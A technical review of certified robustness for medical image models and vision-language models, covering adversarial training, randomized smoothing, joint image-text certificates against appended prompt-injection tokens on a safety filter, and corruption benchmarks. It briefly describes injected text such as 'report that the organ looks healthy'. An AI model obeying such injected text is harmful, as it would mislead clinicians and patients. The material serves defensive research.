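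To defend the model, the researchers included attacked inputs in both stages. They found the perturbations with PGD, using five steps of 0.002 and a limit of 0.01. The table shows accuracy averaged over the eight types of image:

| Model | Clean images | Under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B, not fine-tuned | 68.75% | 54.38% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, not fine-tuned | 78.00% | 59.50% |
| Fine-tuned, direct answer | 95.43% | 26.07% |
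| Fine-tuned, with reasoning | 94.25% | 25.14% |
| Defended, direct answer | 92.77% | 82.27% |
| Defended, with reasoning | 91.47% | 84.45% |

The defence lowers clean accuracy by about three points and raises accuracy under attack by 56 to 59 points. That gain is measured against a model that ordinary fine-tuning had made much more fragile. Compared with the original Qwen3-VL-4B, the gain under attack is about 25 points. This figure is approximate, because the original model's scores are whole percentages for every type of image, which suggests a test set of only about 100 images per type.

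The attack may also have been weak. It reduced the number of MedGemma's correct answers by about a fifth, whereas the white-box attacks by Shiroshima and Takemoto succeeded against it more than 80% of the time. The two studies used different images and probably different perturbation limits. The evaluation section does not give the size of the test perturbations.

The researchers tested only PGD attacks on the image, and they acknowledge that they did not exhaustively test other methods, changes to the text or attacks aimed at the reasoning. This matters for their claim that reasoning makes the model more robust. The reasoning version did better by about two points, but it had also received an extra stage of training on attacked images. Reasoning may also make PGD less effective, because PGD needs a gradient and the words chosen during reasoning do not provide one. An attack designed for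 reasoning models could reverse the ranking.

The certificate works as it does for a classifier. Software extracts the final answer from each response to a noisy image, and the most common answer wins. The reasoning doesn't affect the vote, so an attack could change the explanation without changing the certified answer.

*SafeMed-R1* gives the certification procedure and the formula for the radius but reports no certified accuracy, so the 84.45% is an empirical result. Certified accuracy could be far lower, because the described training does not include the Gaussian noise that smoothing adds. The paper also says that certifying large models requires a lot of computation and that scaling certification to realistic medical workloads is an open problem.

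### What certification would cost

Certifying one answer with 10,000 noisy copies takes 10,000 generations. At one second each, that is 2.8 hours per question. A department that asked one question about each of 200 scans a day would need 23 processors running around the clock.

Even so, *SafeMed-R1* could probably have included certificates for a sample of questions. At one second per generation, certifying the full test set would take a single processor 5.6 years, but certifying 500 questions would take 58 days. The 16 processors used for training could certify those 500 in less than four days. The paper reports 2,688 hours of training, or 112 days.

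Processing many noisy copies at once is much faster. Seferis and colleagues ran LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, on four A100 graphics processors. Up to about 50 copies took hardly longer than one, at around 1.6 seconds. The table shows their times for larger numbers, along with the average radius that their formula predicts, as a share of what unlimited sampling would give at α = 0.001:

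| Noisy copies | One at a time, 1 second each | Together on four processors | Predicted average radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 seconds | 46% |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 38 seconds | 83% |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | about 6 minutes (extrapolated) | 95% |

The formula is 1 − 1.64z/√n, where n is the number of copies and z is 3.29 for this α. It assumes that the winning category usually gets more than 70% of the votes.

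Seferis and colleagues say that two to three orders of magnitude fewer samples suffice "with minimal loss". In their experiment, the average radius with 100 copies was about half that with 10,000, and certified accuracy, averaged over all radii, fell by about 15%. Halving the radius is a substantial loss, but it may be acceptable if the alternative is no certificate. A small first batch can also show when certification will fail. For one prompt, most of the answers were in the wrong category, which a handful of copies would have been enough to reveal.

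These experiments certified that a model would keep refusing harmful requests, using Gemma 2 as the second model. Medical reports may be longer than refusals, and the second model has to process every report.

### Certifying the image encoder instead

Another way to reduce the cost is to smooth only the image encoder and generate the text once. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, average the embeddings of many noisy copies. They prove a lower limit on the cosine similarity between this average for an attacked image and the embedding of the clean image:

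similarity ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ‖δ‖/σ) − 1

Here S measures how similar embeddings stay when noise is added. It is halfway between 1 and the average similarity of the clean and noisy embeddings. The guarantee doesn't depend on the task, so one certificate could cover many questions about the same scan.

Ordinary encoders do poorly. For CLIP at σ = 0.25, the similarity stays above 0.5 only up to an average radius of 0.12. Xia and colleagues added a small denoiser before the encoder and a correction module after it, without changing the encoder. This raised the average radius to 0.27 at σ = 0.25 and to 0.46 at σ = 0.5. The tests used everyday photographs.

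A similarity of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees between the embeddings, and the theorem does not guarantee that a language model would write the same report for an embedding that far away. The certified embedding in these tests also summarises the whole image, while many generative models receive separate embeddings for different parts of it.

For image-text classifiers, the limit on similarity can be used to guarantee the label, but when two labels have close scores, the attacked embedding must stay very similar to the clean one. Suppose a patch has a similarity of 0.31 to "tumour" and 0.27 to "normal tissue", and the two label embeddings have a similarity of 0.9 to each other. The label is guaranteed only while the attacked embedding's similarity to the clean one is above 0.996. The average radii for CLIP imply that even its noisy embeddings typically reach a similarity of only about 0.92,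 so this patch would get no certificate.

*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that certification fits individual perception components best. The survey describes it as still challenging to certify the whole chain, including how a model combines image and text and generates words one by one.

### Why separate certificates do not add up

All the certificates so far assume that the question stays the same. Someone who can alter a scan may also be able to alter the accompanying text, and separate certificates for the image and the text do not cover changes to both at once.

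Separate certificates for the image and the text do not guarantee that the answer will stay the same when both change. For example, a simple model might add an image score to a text score and report "tumour" if the total exceeds 10. A patient's scan scores 6 and the referral letter scores 5. If an attacker can lower each score by at most 0.8, changing only one leaves the total at 10.2 or higher, so both separate certificates are valid. Changing both can lower the total to 9.4, and the model then no longer reports the tumour.

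Delattre and colleagues prove a more general version. As with images alone, the worst-case classifier ranks noisy inputs by how much more likely they are after the attack than before it. Now each input consists of a noisy text and a noisy image. In their counterexample, the text is either word a, which is equally likely before and after the attack, or word b, which is M times as likely after it. With σ = 1, the logarithm of the combined ratio is

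log γ(text) + r·z − r²/2

where γ is 1 for word a and M for word b, r is the size of the image change, and z is the noisy image's position in the direction of that change. The worst-case classifier draws its boundary at one value of this sum. If M is 20 and r is 1, the boundary for the image is 3 units closer when the text contains word b. Separate certificates assume that the image boundary is the same for both words, so combining them misses the worst case.

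Their joint certificate, with budget (d, ε), guarantees the same decision if an attacker changes or adds up to d tokens and alters the image by up to ε in L2 norm. To compute it, the system adds Gaussian noise to the image and randomly replaces tokens in the text, then counts the votes as usual. For each d, it calculates the lowest share of votes the decision could keep under any permitted attack, and finds the largest ε at which the decision still stands.

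### Results on harmful memes

Delattre and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-Guard, a model that labels image-text pairs as safe or unsafe. They selected 400 memes in which the image and caption each passed as safe alone but were unsafe together. Medical evidence can combine in a similar way, since a shadow on an X-ray may mean something different if the text mentions recent surgery.

In the main test, the attacker could only append tokens, as in some prompt injections. On 100 memes for which at least one method gave a certificate, the averages were:

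| Method | Image radius | Appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image certificate only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text certificate only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Joint certificate | 3.76, with one appended token | 3.07 |

Protecting both inputs reduced the share of examples certified only slightly compared with protecting one. At σ = 0.5, the system certified 38% of examples against three appended tokens and an image change of 0.5. It certified almost none against five tokens, and an instruction such as "report that the organ looks healthy" is longer than five tokens.

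The image radii look far better than those for tissue slides because the decision rule is different. The filter flags a meme if more than 0.0046% of the votes, or about one in 22,000, are "unsafe". It needs such a low threshold because the text noise replaces each appended token with a probability of 25%, and the clean and attacked prompts look the same only when it has replaced all of them. An attacker who adds one token could, in the worst case, reduce the "unsafe" share from nearly 100% to about 25%, so a majority vote could not certify even that attack. With three tokens, the share could fall below 2%.

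A diagnostic model cannot use the same method, because if it reported cancer whenever one noisy copy in 22,000 looked cancerous, it would probably alarm many healthy patients. The main test set contained only unsafe memes, so the results do not show how many harmless memes the filter would flag.

The system also needs the position where the genuine prompt ends, because it adds text noise only after that point. A hospital that knew that position could delete everything after it.

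Attackers who can edit the clinical history itself are harder to stop. LLaVA-Guard's accuracy at σ = 0.5 was 94% when the noise affected only appended tokens, but fell to about 34% when it could replace any token in the text. The joint certificate then covered an average of 0.33 changed tokens, so it usually did not protect against even one. Delattre and colleagues note that changing one or two tokens is often enough to change whether a prompt is unsafe, and edits that small are often enough to reverse the meaning of a clinical history too.

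*CluCERT* (2025) uses gentler noise that replaces words with others of similar meaning. This should preserve more of the text, though words that a language model scores as similar can have opposite meanings in medicine, such as "hypertension" and "hypotension". The method certifies a label for text alone, so it would not cover changes to the scan.

### Subsampling both inputs

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) deletes most of each input instead of adding noise. It repeatedly keeps a small random part of each input, classifies what it kept and takes a majority vote. If the attacker has altered only a few pixels or words, many of the random samples will contain none of them. The certificate holds as long as the attacker changes, adds or deletes no more than a set number of elements in each input. The size of each change doesn't matter, so this approach suits defence against conspicuous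 changes to a small area, which have a large L2 norm.

In one test, Wang and colleagues' system recognised emotions from video and sound. For each sample, it kept 5 of 108 image frames and 1,000 of 79,380 audio frames. If an attacker alters eight frames of each kind, about 61% of the samples contain no altered frame. The system certified more than 40% of the test clips against this attack, while an earlier method that samples from all the frames together certified none. With ten altered frames of each kind, certified accuracy fell to zero, probably because 100 samples per clip were too few to prove the near-unanimous vote required.

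The other test was to find the road in images from a car. No test used medical data. The method works best when the evidence is spread throughout the input, as when a road fills much of an image or an emotion lasts for many frames. A small lung nodule may occupy only a few dozen pixels, and most samples would lose its outline.

Delattre and colleagues found a similar problem with memes. When they subsampled the input by keeping a random half of the image patches and words, the average share of "unsafe" votes fell from 100% to 12%, and they report no certifiable examples. But the comparison seems unfair to subsampling. An average of 12% is far above the 0.0046% threshold they used for their own method, so they must have applied a stricter one here. Subsampling did reduce accuracy, but the paper does not show that it would fail under the same threshold.

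### When the labels or the question change

Nirala and colleagues wanted to reuse an image-text classifier's old certificates when a user rewords its labels. They found that label sentences with nearly identical embeddings often gave very different votes, even when cosine similarity was above 0.98, although they had expected the votes to be similar.

They then classified 10,000 noisy copies of each image with the new wording and looked for an old wording that gave almost the same answers. If the two disagreed on less than 1% of copies, they reused the old certificate with a slightly smaller radius. Otherwise, they certified the image from scratch with 100,000 copies. At σ = 0.25, only about 30% of ImageNet photographs had a close enough match among 70 old wordings. For one version of CLIP, this method made certification 1.3 times faster, but at σ = 1.0 it was slightly slower than certifying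 every image from scratch.

Reusing stored image embeddings works much better, since it is 46 times as fast and produces exactly the same certificates. But the embeddings take up hundreds of megabytes per image at each noise level, so an archive of 10,000 scans could need several terabytes.

Nirala and colleagues measure changes after CLIP has rescaled the image, which divides pixel values by about 0.27. A radius of 0.5 on their scale is only about 0.13 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, so comparing their certificates with others requires putting the radii on the same scale first.

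A generative model benefits less from stored embeddings. The question affects every word of the answer, so if it is reworded, the model must generate a new answer for each noisy copy. Generating answers accounts for most of the computing time. If only the categories change, the hospital can sort the existing reports again. Ten thousand short reports take up about 10 megabytes, so a department could keep them and add "pneumothorax on the left" to its list of categories without generating any new text.

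## What does a certified radius mean for a diagnosis?

A certified radius of 1.5 covers a change of about one grey level across a whole scan, which is too small for anyone to see. It also covers the addition of a small, faint nodule, which should change the diagnosis. Patient movement or a new scanner usually alters an image by far more than 1.5.

### From radius to grey levels

If every value in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image shifts by the same amount, the L2 norm of the change is about 388 times that amount, because 388 is the square root of the number of values. Hussein and colleagues measured their radii on images of this size with values from 0 to 1, so the conversion applies directly to their results. The table shows the largest change each radius covers, in grey levels out of 255:

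| Certified radius | If every value changes equally | If only a 5 by 5 pixel patch changes | If only one pixel changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 7 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 15 | 74 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 44 | 221 |

Even a radius of 1.5 does not cover turning a single pixel from black to white. That changes three colour values by 1 each, which gives an L2 norm of 1.73.

An attack that can shift every pixel value by up to 8 levels can reach an L2 norm of about 12. With 10,000 noisy copies, smoothing can certify a radius of at most 3.2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, so covering this attack would take a σ of about 3.8. That is almost four times the full range from black to white, and noise that large would wipe out nearly all diagnostic detail.

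### Findings small enough to fit inside the radius

Suppose a nodule on a chest X-ray covers 5 by 5 pixels and is brighter than its surroundings by 0.05, or 13 grey levels. If the image shows a chest 40 cm across, the nodule is about 9 mm wide. Its L2 norm is

0.05 × √(25 × 3) ≈ 0.43

The factor of 3 comes from the software copying the grey image into three colour channels. If an X-ray has a certified radius of 1.5 for "normal", the answer provably stays "normal" when this nodule appears. Eleven such nodules in separate places have a combined norm of 1.44, so the answer would stay "normal" with all eleven.

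There is also a limit on how large the radii can be if the classifier gets both images right. The certified regions around the healthy image and the image with the nodule can't overlap, because an image in both regions would need two labels. The two radii can therefore add up to at most 0.43, or about 0.22 each if they are equal. The same calculation works for other findings. The sizes and contrasts below are invented, and real lesions have softer edges:

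| Finding | Size and contrast | L2 norm | Largest equal radius for both images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint nodule | 5 by 5 pixels, 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Thin fracture line | 1 by 40 pixels, 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Cluster of calcifications | 5 single pixels, 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Clearly visible nodule | 10 by 10 pixels, 0.10 | 1.73 | 0.87 |
| Pneumonia | 60 by 60 pixels, 0.15 | 15.6 | 7.8 |

A hospital could use figures like these to set a maximum radius for each finding as well as a minimum. For pneumonia, the maximum could be far larger than any radius yet certified for a medical classifier, but for a faint nodule, even 0.25 on both images would be too large. The maximum also depends on the classifier's task, since one that only distinguishes COVID from healthy lungs need not change its output when a nodule is present.

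Small findings can get lost in the noise that smoothing adds. Suppose an ideal reader knows exactly where the nodule would be and what it would look like, and only has to decide whether a noisy copy contains it. If half the copies do, the reader's lowest possible error rate is Φ(−d/2σ), by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, where d is the nodule's L2 norm. For the faint nodule, this is 1.5% at σ = 0.1, 19% at σ = 0.25 and 33% at σ = 0.5. A real classifier has to search the whole image, so it will do worse. Certifying a radius of 1.5 with 10,000 copies requires a σ of at least 0.47, and at that level many classifiers would probably miss the nodule.

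### Excessive invariance

Researchers call it excessive invariance when the correct answer changes but the model's answer does not. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported that classifiers trained to withstand small perturbations were more prone to this problem than undefended ones.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the problem in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They used a classifier that had a certified accuracy of 87% at an L∞ radius of 0.4 on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They altered digits within that radius to look like other digits and had 40 people label the results. An automated method changed the label that people gave to 37 of 100 digits, and editing by hand did so for 88% of 50 digits.

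The classifier kept the original label for 96% of the automated examples, but its output matched the human labels for only 63%. On the hand-edited digits, it matched them 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label for images that now showed a different digit.

Defences made this worse. An undefended model agreed with the new human label on 33% of the digits that people read differently after changes of up to 0.3, while a model trained against attacks of that size agreed on none of them.

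It would help to have a measure of distance that always puts two scans with the same diagnosis closer together than two scans with different diagnoses. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because anyone who had it could diagnose a new scan by finding the nearest labelled one.

They trace the problem partly to the training data. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to whether a digit is an 8, and small perturbations barely change that number. A classifier can score well by relying on such clues without learning the digit's shape. Similarly, if overall haziness separates most pneumonia from most healthy lungs in a test set of X-rays, a classifier could use it to achieve high accuracy and large radii, yet miss a small patch of disease. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits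 reduced the problem but did not remove it.

Later work tries to treat the two kinds of change differently. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) divides the images within a norm limit into those that keep their true label and those that don't. A medical certificate should ideally cover only the first group. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) found that training on both kinds of altered image at once gave relatively high robustness to both. It also found that an earlier algorithm had mislabelled altered images, so it used labels from people for training. For scans, radiologists would have to provide those labels.

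Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments on medical images. The danger there is probably narrower, because the MNIST limit allowed such large changes. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.4 gives an L2 norm of 11.2, many times the radii certified for medical classifiers. At those smaller radii, only small or faint findings are at risk.

### Shrinking and windowing

A certificate applies to the numbers that enter the model, not to the file the hospital stores. Suppose the stored image is 2,240 by 2,240 pixels and the software averages each 10 by 10 block into one pixel. Averaging reduces the L2 norm of any change by a factor of at least ten, so a radius of 1.5 for the model's input guarantees a radius of 15 for the file. But the file has 100 times as many pixels, so the guarantee still covers a uniform shift of only about one grey level.

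Shrinking the image can also bring a finding inside the radius. A calcification of 5 by 5 pixels with a contrast of 0.3 has an L2 norm of 2.6 in the stored file. If it falls within one block, it becomes a single pixel with a contrast of 0.075 and a norm of 0.13. A certified radius of 0.25 then covers the change from an image without the calcification to one with it.

Some programs shrink an image by keeping one pixel from each block and discarding the rest. The radius for the kept pixels remains 1.5, but the other 99% can change without limit because the model never receives them. An attacker could draw a tumour in the discarded pixels, and a radiologist who opened the file would see it even though it was absent from the model's input.

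CT scans need a further step called windowing. The scanner measures how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays, in Hounsfield units, and the software maps a chosen range of these units to the scale from black to white. The table shows what this does to a lesion of 5 by 5 pixels that differs from its surroundings by 20 units:

| Window | Width in Hounsfield units | Contrast on the 0-to-1 scale | L2 norm | Within a radius of 1.5? |
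|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 1,500 | 0.013 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Soft tissue | 400 | 0.05 | 0.43 | Yes |
| Brain | 80 | 0.25 | 2.17 | No |

A certified radius for a CT classifier therefore means little unless the vendor also states the window. A narrow window makes a subtle lesion stand out more, but it also magnifies an attacker's changes. Values outside the window become black or white, so neither an attack nor a finding in that range can affect the model.

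The settings must also stay fixed. Some programs stretch each image so that its darkest value becomes 0 and its brightest becomes 1. If an attacker makes one pixel twice as bright as any other, the program halves all the other values. If they averaged 0.5 before, the change to the model's input has an L2 norm of at least 97, although the attacker altered only one pixel in the file. Fixed scaling prevents this attack, but someone who can change the display settings, as Chen and colleagues did, can still move the input far outside the certified region.

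### Motion, noise and other artefacts

Ordinary variation is also large by these standards. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, or five grey levels, has an L2 norm of about 7.8. A smoothed classifier will probably give the same prediction despite this noise, because it votes on much noisier copies of the image, but the certificate does not guarantee this. Probabilistic robustness suits this kind of variation better because it covers most random changes instead of every change up to a certain size. The benchmarks below test models without certificates and show how much their answers vary in practice.

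*Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts* (Cheng, Ong and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, MedGemma and the image-text classifier BiomedCLIP. The study used 200 images each of brain MRI, chest X-ray and retinal OCT (a scan of the layers at the back of the eye). Half of each set showed disease. The researchers altered the images with noise, motion, uneven brightness, rotation or cropping, at a weak level that left them readable and a strong level that did not.

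| Images | Accuracy on originals | Relative change with weak artefacts | Strong artefacts that the models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 64.5% | −3.3% | 19.4% |
| Retinal OCT | 60.2% | −9.1% | 12.8% |
| Chest X-ray | 60.4% | −10.5% | 11.5% |

Individual results differ widely from the averages. Weak noise reduced BiomedCLIP's accuracy on chest X-rays from 76.0% to 46.6%, worse than guessing. Cropping improved some MRI results, probably because it removed empty background. When prompted to reason step by step, MedGemma described one finding but concluded another on 20% of the original X-rays and 43% of those with weak motion.

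The low rates for strong artefacts matter more for safety, because a model that can't read an image should refuse to answer. Prompt wording made a large difference. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 63% of MRI images with one type of strong artefact when it could answer freely, but 5% when it had to choose a category. BiomedCLIP can only choose between labels, so it has no way to report a bad image. Smoothing lets it abstain when no label wins a clear majority, but a badly blurred scan may still produce one.

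Cheng and colleagues applied one artificial artefact at a time, whereas real artefacts often occur together. They also tested retinal photographs with real defects. MedGemma's accuracy was 41% lower on degraded but readable photographs than on good ones, but it flagged 78% of the unreadable photographs. The study counted refusals as wrong answers, which probably makes the cautious models look worse than they are.

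### When stability hides a useless model

Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025), in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, built MediMeta-C, a benchmark for image-text classifiers. It applies seven corruptions, such as noise, blur and changes in contrast, at five strengths to five medical datasets. Their headline scores compare each model's errors with those of ordinary CLIP, but the raw accuracies are more revealing. RobustMedCLIP is their own version of BioMedCLIP, which they adapted using 10% of the clean training images:

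| Images | Model | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy with corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, three classes | BioMedCLIP | 37.5% | 38.0% |
| Mammography, two classes | UniMedCLIP | 39.6% | 39.6% |
| Chest X-ray, three classes | RobustMedCLIP | 60.9% | 50.8% |
| Retinal OCT, four classes | RobustMedCLIP | 67.7% | 48.2% |
| Blood cells, eight classes | RobustMedCLIP | 80.1% | 42.7% |

UniMedCLIP scored exactly 39.57% on clean mammograms and under every corruption, so it almost certainly gave every image the same label. It looks stable only because the image has no effect on its answer. RobustMedCLIP lost far more accuracy, especially on blood cells, but it started with some diagnostic ability. Imam and colleagues describe it as more robust because it made fewer errors than the others on most corrupted images. That is a good reason to prefer it, but it does not mean corruption affects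 it less.

For generative models, the size of the drop in performance depends heavily on the task and the strength of the corruption. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied 40 perturbations across eight types of imaging, 28 of which imitate problems specific to medical imaging, such as metal streaks in CT. Five models answered questions, wrote captions or located structures, with 500 examples per task. In question answering, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell 36 points from 67.0%, while MedGemma lost 3.1 points. In the location task, for which the researchers had fine-tuned the medical models, MedGemma fell from 65.4% to 22.3%.

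Cui and colleagues scored captions by their overlap with reference captions, and by this measure the captions seemed almost unaffected. But the score hardly changes if "no fracture" becomes "fracture", so it is weak evidence of whether the captions were still medically correct.

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) found much smaller drops when they tested 40 models on *MedQ-Deg*, a benchmark with 24,894 questions and 18 kinds of degradation. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost less than 3 points, and the average model lost 3.0, falling to 36.6%. One likely reason for the difference is how the two teams set corruption strength. Cui and colleagues used structural similarity, which went as low as 0.5, while in *MedQ-Deg* three radiologists chose levels at which a diagnosis was still possible. The radiologists' levels are more relevant to clinical use, since nobody should expect a diagnosis from an image that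 a radiologist can't read.

### New scanners

A change of scanner affects every image a hospital produces. A uniform colour shift of five levels in a pathology slide has an L2 norm of 7.6. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (Carloni, Brattoli et al., 2025) used a dataset from several scanners and found that large pathology models can still give different outputs for the same tissue.

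*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites an evaluation of 20 such models across 34 medical centres, which found them persistently sensitive to non-biological differences. It also cites a study of identical slides scanned on different devices. The models' ability to rank diseased samples above healthy ones stayed largely stable, but their predicted probabilities shifted.

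Such a shift can change diagnoses even when the ranking is perfect. Suppose a system reports a tumour above a probability of 50%, and healthy patches score up to 40% on the old scanner. If a new scanner raises every score by 15 points, the system will report tumours in some healthy patches, and each of those wrong answers could still have a valid certificate.

### Rare anatomy

A model can also misread an image that has no defect or alteration. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 100 images of typical anatomy and 100 of unusual anatomy, using simple questions such as how many kidneys were visible. Average accuracy was 71% on typical anatomy and 28% on unusual anatomy. GPT-5 scored 80% and 44%, and MedGemma 70% and 33%. Three medical students averaged 91% and 83%, so most of the unusual images were readable.

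The wrong answers tended to describe normal anatomy. When a patient's kidneys had fused into one, the models answered "two" in 96% of cases, and when a hand had extra fingers, they answered "five" in 74%. Larger models did no better. In the Qwen3-VL family, accuracy on unusual anatomy was 25.0% for the smallest model and 25.9% for the largest. Most models improved by 4 to 14 points when the prompt mentioned rare anatomy, but a large gap remained. Leading models answered "unsure" for only 2.5% of the unusual images, although they had the option.

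These questions tested perception rather than diagnosis, and Mayer and colleagues caution that the results do not directly show worse care for patients with unusual anatomy. The results do suggest that the models often answer based on what is usual instead of what the image shows, and such answers could have large certified radii.

### When the certified answer is wrong

Suppose a smoothed classifier receives a scan of a fused kidney, and 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies get the label "two separate kidneys". At σ = 0.25, this wrong label has a certified radius of 0.55, the same as a correct label would have with the same votes.

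Agreement between a model's answers is generally a poor guide to their accuracy. Liu and colleagues asked models the same question ten times and measured confidence by how consistent the answers were. As the images got worse, the models became less accurate, but the consistency of their answers did not fall enough to reflect this. The answers varied because of random word choice, not noise added to the image, so the result does not transfer directly to smoothing. But smoothing also derives its radius from agreement alone.

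Certified accuracy hides the problem because a wrong answer counts as a failure whether or not it has a certificate. Take the valid, fixed-token results of Hussein and colleagues on colon tissue. Of 500 patches, the classifier labelled 406 correctly and certified 338 of those at a radius of 0.25. The other 94 had a wrong label or none. What a certificate says about the diagnosis depends on how many of those 94 also had one:

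| Wrong answers with a certificate | Share of certified answers that are correct |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 47 | 88% |
| 94 | 78% |

The classifier's overall accuracy was 81%, so in the last case a certified answer would be slightly less likely to be correct than an average one. The main results tables don't show which case applies, so a pathologist can't tell whether to trust certified answers more than others. Developers could settle this by reporting how many wrong answers they certified at each radius.

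With hand-written prompts and strong noise, the same model seems to have given every patch the same label. If so, about 89% of the patches probably had a wrong label with a certified radius of at least 1.5.

A certificate can still help a hospital investigate such an error, because it rules out perturbations smaller than the certified radius as the cause. Investigators can then focus on the preprocessing, the model and larger perturbations.

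## What other guarantees can be given for diagnostic images?

Researchers have also developed guarantees for the outline of an organ, a model's confidence, changes described in words and average failure rates, and have built networks that provide certificates without sampling. Some guarantees hold for each image, while others hold only on average or depend on an approximation. Three of the six approaches below have results on medical images, but none has results on a Med-VLM.

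### Certified outlines

A segmentation model labels every pixel of an image, for example as lung, heart or background. Randomized smoothing extends to such models by holding a separate vote for each pixel. However, a few pixels on a blurred border will always have close votes, and these limit the radius that can be certified for the whole outline. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes how an earlier method, SegCertify, avoids this problem. SegCertify fixes a threshold τ in advance and abstains on every pixel whose winning label has a share of the votes below τ. All other pixels get the same radius, σΦ⁻¹(τ).

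Laousy, Araujo and colleagues published the first certified results for medical segmentation in *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023). They made 100 noisy copies of each image, cleaned each copy with one step of a diffusion model and ran an ordinary segmentation model on the result. With τ = 0.75, the radius is 0.67σ. They also corrected for the large number of votes, so that all the certified pixels in an image are stable together with a probability of at least 99.9%. For an X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels, the simplest such correction would require 97 of the 100 copies to agree on a pixel, and theirs is slightly more lenient.

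They scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between two outlines divided by their combined size. It equals 1 for a perfect match. The table shows their results with ResUNet++, the most robust of three segmentation models:

| Structure | Certified Dice at radius 0.17 | At 0.34 | At 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Heart | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
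| Skin lesions | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Clavicles | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.28 |

Two further sets of lung X-rays gave similar results to the first. Under noise, the model still performs well on large organs but not on thin structures such as the clavicles, where it scored 0.93 without noise. Noise would probably also reduce its performance on small tumours. The radii are also tiny for images of this size. With pixel values on the usual scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.67 covers a uniform shift of at most a third of a grey level.

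The diffusion model was trained on everyday photographs, yet it worked better on chest X-rays than denoisers that Laousy and colleagues trained on those X-rays. A hospital may therefore not need a medical diffusion model, at least for outlining large organs. The comparison with SegCertify is less convincing. SegCertify's score fell to almost zero at the highest noise level, but its segmentation model was trained only on much weaker noise. At that weaker level, SegCertify did slightly better than the new method.

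A certified outline can still be wrong. On one set of lung X-rays, another of the three models, DeepLabV2, had a certified Dice of 0.04 at radius 0.67 but abstained on only 11% of pixels, so it must have certified most of the lung as background.

The score may also hide abstentions, because Laousy and colleagues ignore the "abstain" label when they calculate it. Suppose a tumour covers 1,000 pixels and the system certifies 600 correctly but abstains on the rest. Leaving out the abstentions gives a perfect Dice of 1.0, while counting them as missed gives 0.75.

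The certified area may be more useful than the Dice score for measuring a lesion. If 900 pixels are certified as tumour, 150 have no certificate and the rest are certified as background, the measured area will stay between 900 and 1,050 pixels under any perturbation within the radius.

Laousy and colleagues tested only two-dimensional images and left CT and MRI volumes to future work. Later papers have used general images. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification* gives some uncertain pixels a coarser label instead of abstaining, so a pixel between two segments of the liver could still count as "liver". *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies the same theorem to heatmaps that show which pixels influenced a model's answer.

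### Certified confidence

A certificate for the label does not protect the model's confidence. An attack could lower the confidence in "tumour" from 95% to 55%, and a hospital that sends only high-confidence cases for urgent review would then delay this case. Confidence is useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

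Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, try to limit how badly an attack can upset calibration. They sort images into bins by the model's confidence and calculate a limit on the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin:

gap under attack ≤ C + √(ln(2/α) / 2m) + L·R

Here C is the gap on clean images, m is the number of images in the bin, α is an error rate of 0.05, and R is the L2 radius. L is the maximum rate at which confidence can change with the image. With C = 0.04, m = 100, L = 0.5 and R = 0.1, the three terms are 0.04, 0.14 and 0.05, so the gap should stay below 23 percentage points.

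A proof would need the confidence's largest rate of change anywhere within the radius. CalCErt uses the gradient at the original image, but the confidence may change much faster a short distance away. Suppose the confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where the score s is 7 for the original image and falls by 70 per unit of distance. The confidence starts at 99.9%, where the curve is almost flat, so the formula gives a maximum drop of only 0.6 percentage points at a distance of 0.1, when the true confidence there is 50%. The approximation can therefore greatly underestimate the drop for very confident answers, which doctors are most likely to trust.

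Another problem with the formula is that its middle term covers the error from having only m images, but not the accuracy lost to the attack. Suppose a model classifies 45 of 100 images correctly, with a confidence of 45%. If another label scores almost as high on each of those 45, a tiny perturbation can make it score higher. Accuracy then falls to zero while confidence hardly changes, so the gap between them is about 45 points, although the formula might allow only 15. Fillioux and colleagues acknowledge that they do not guarantee accuracy under attack, but accuracy is part of the quantity they are trying to bound.

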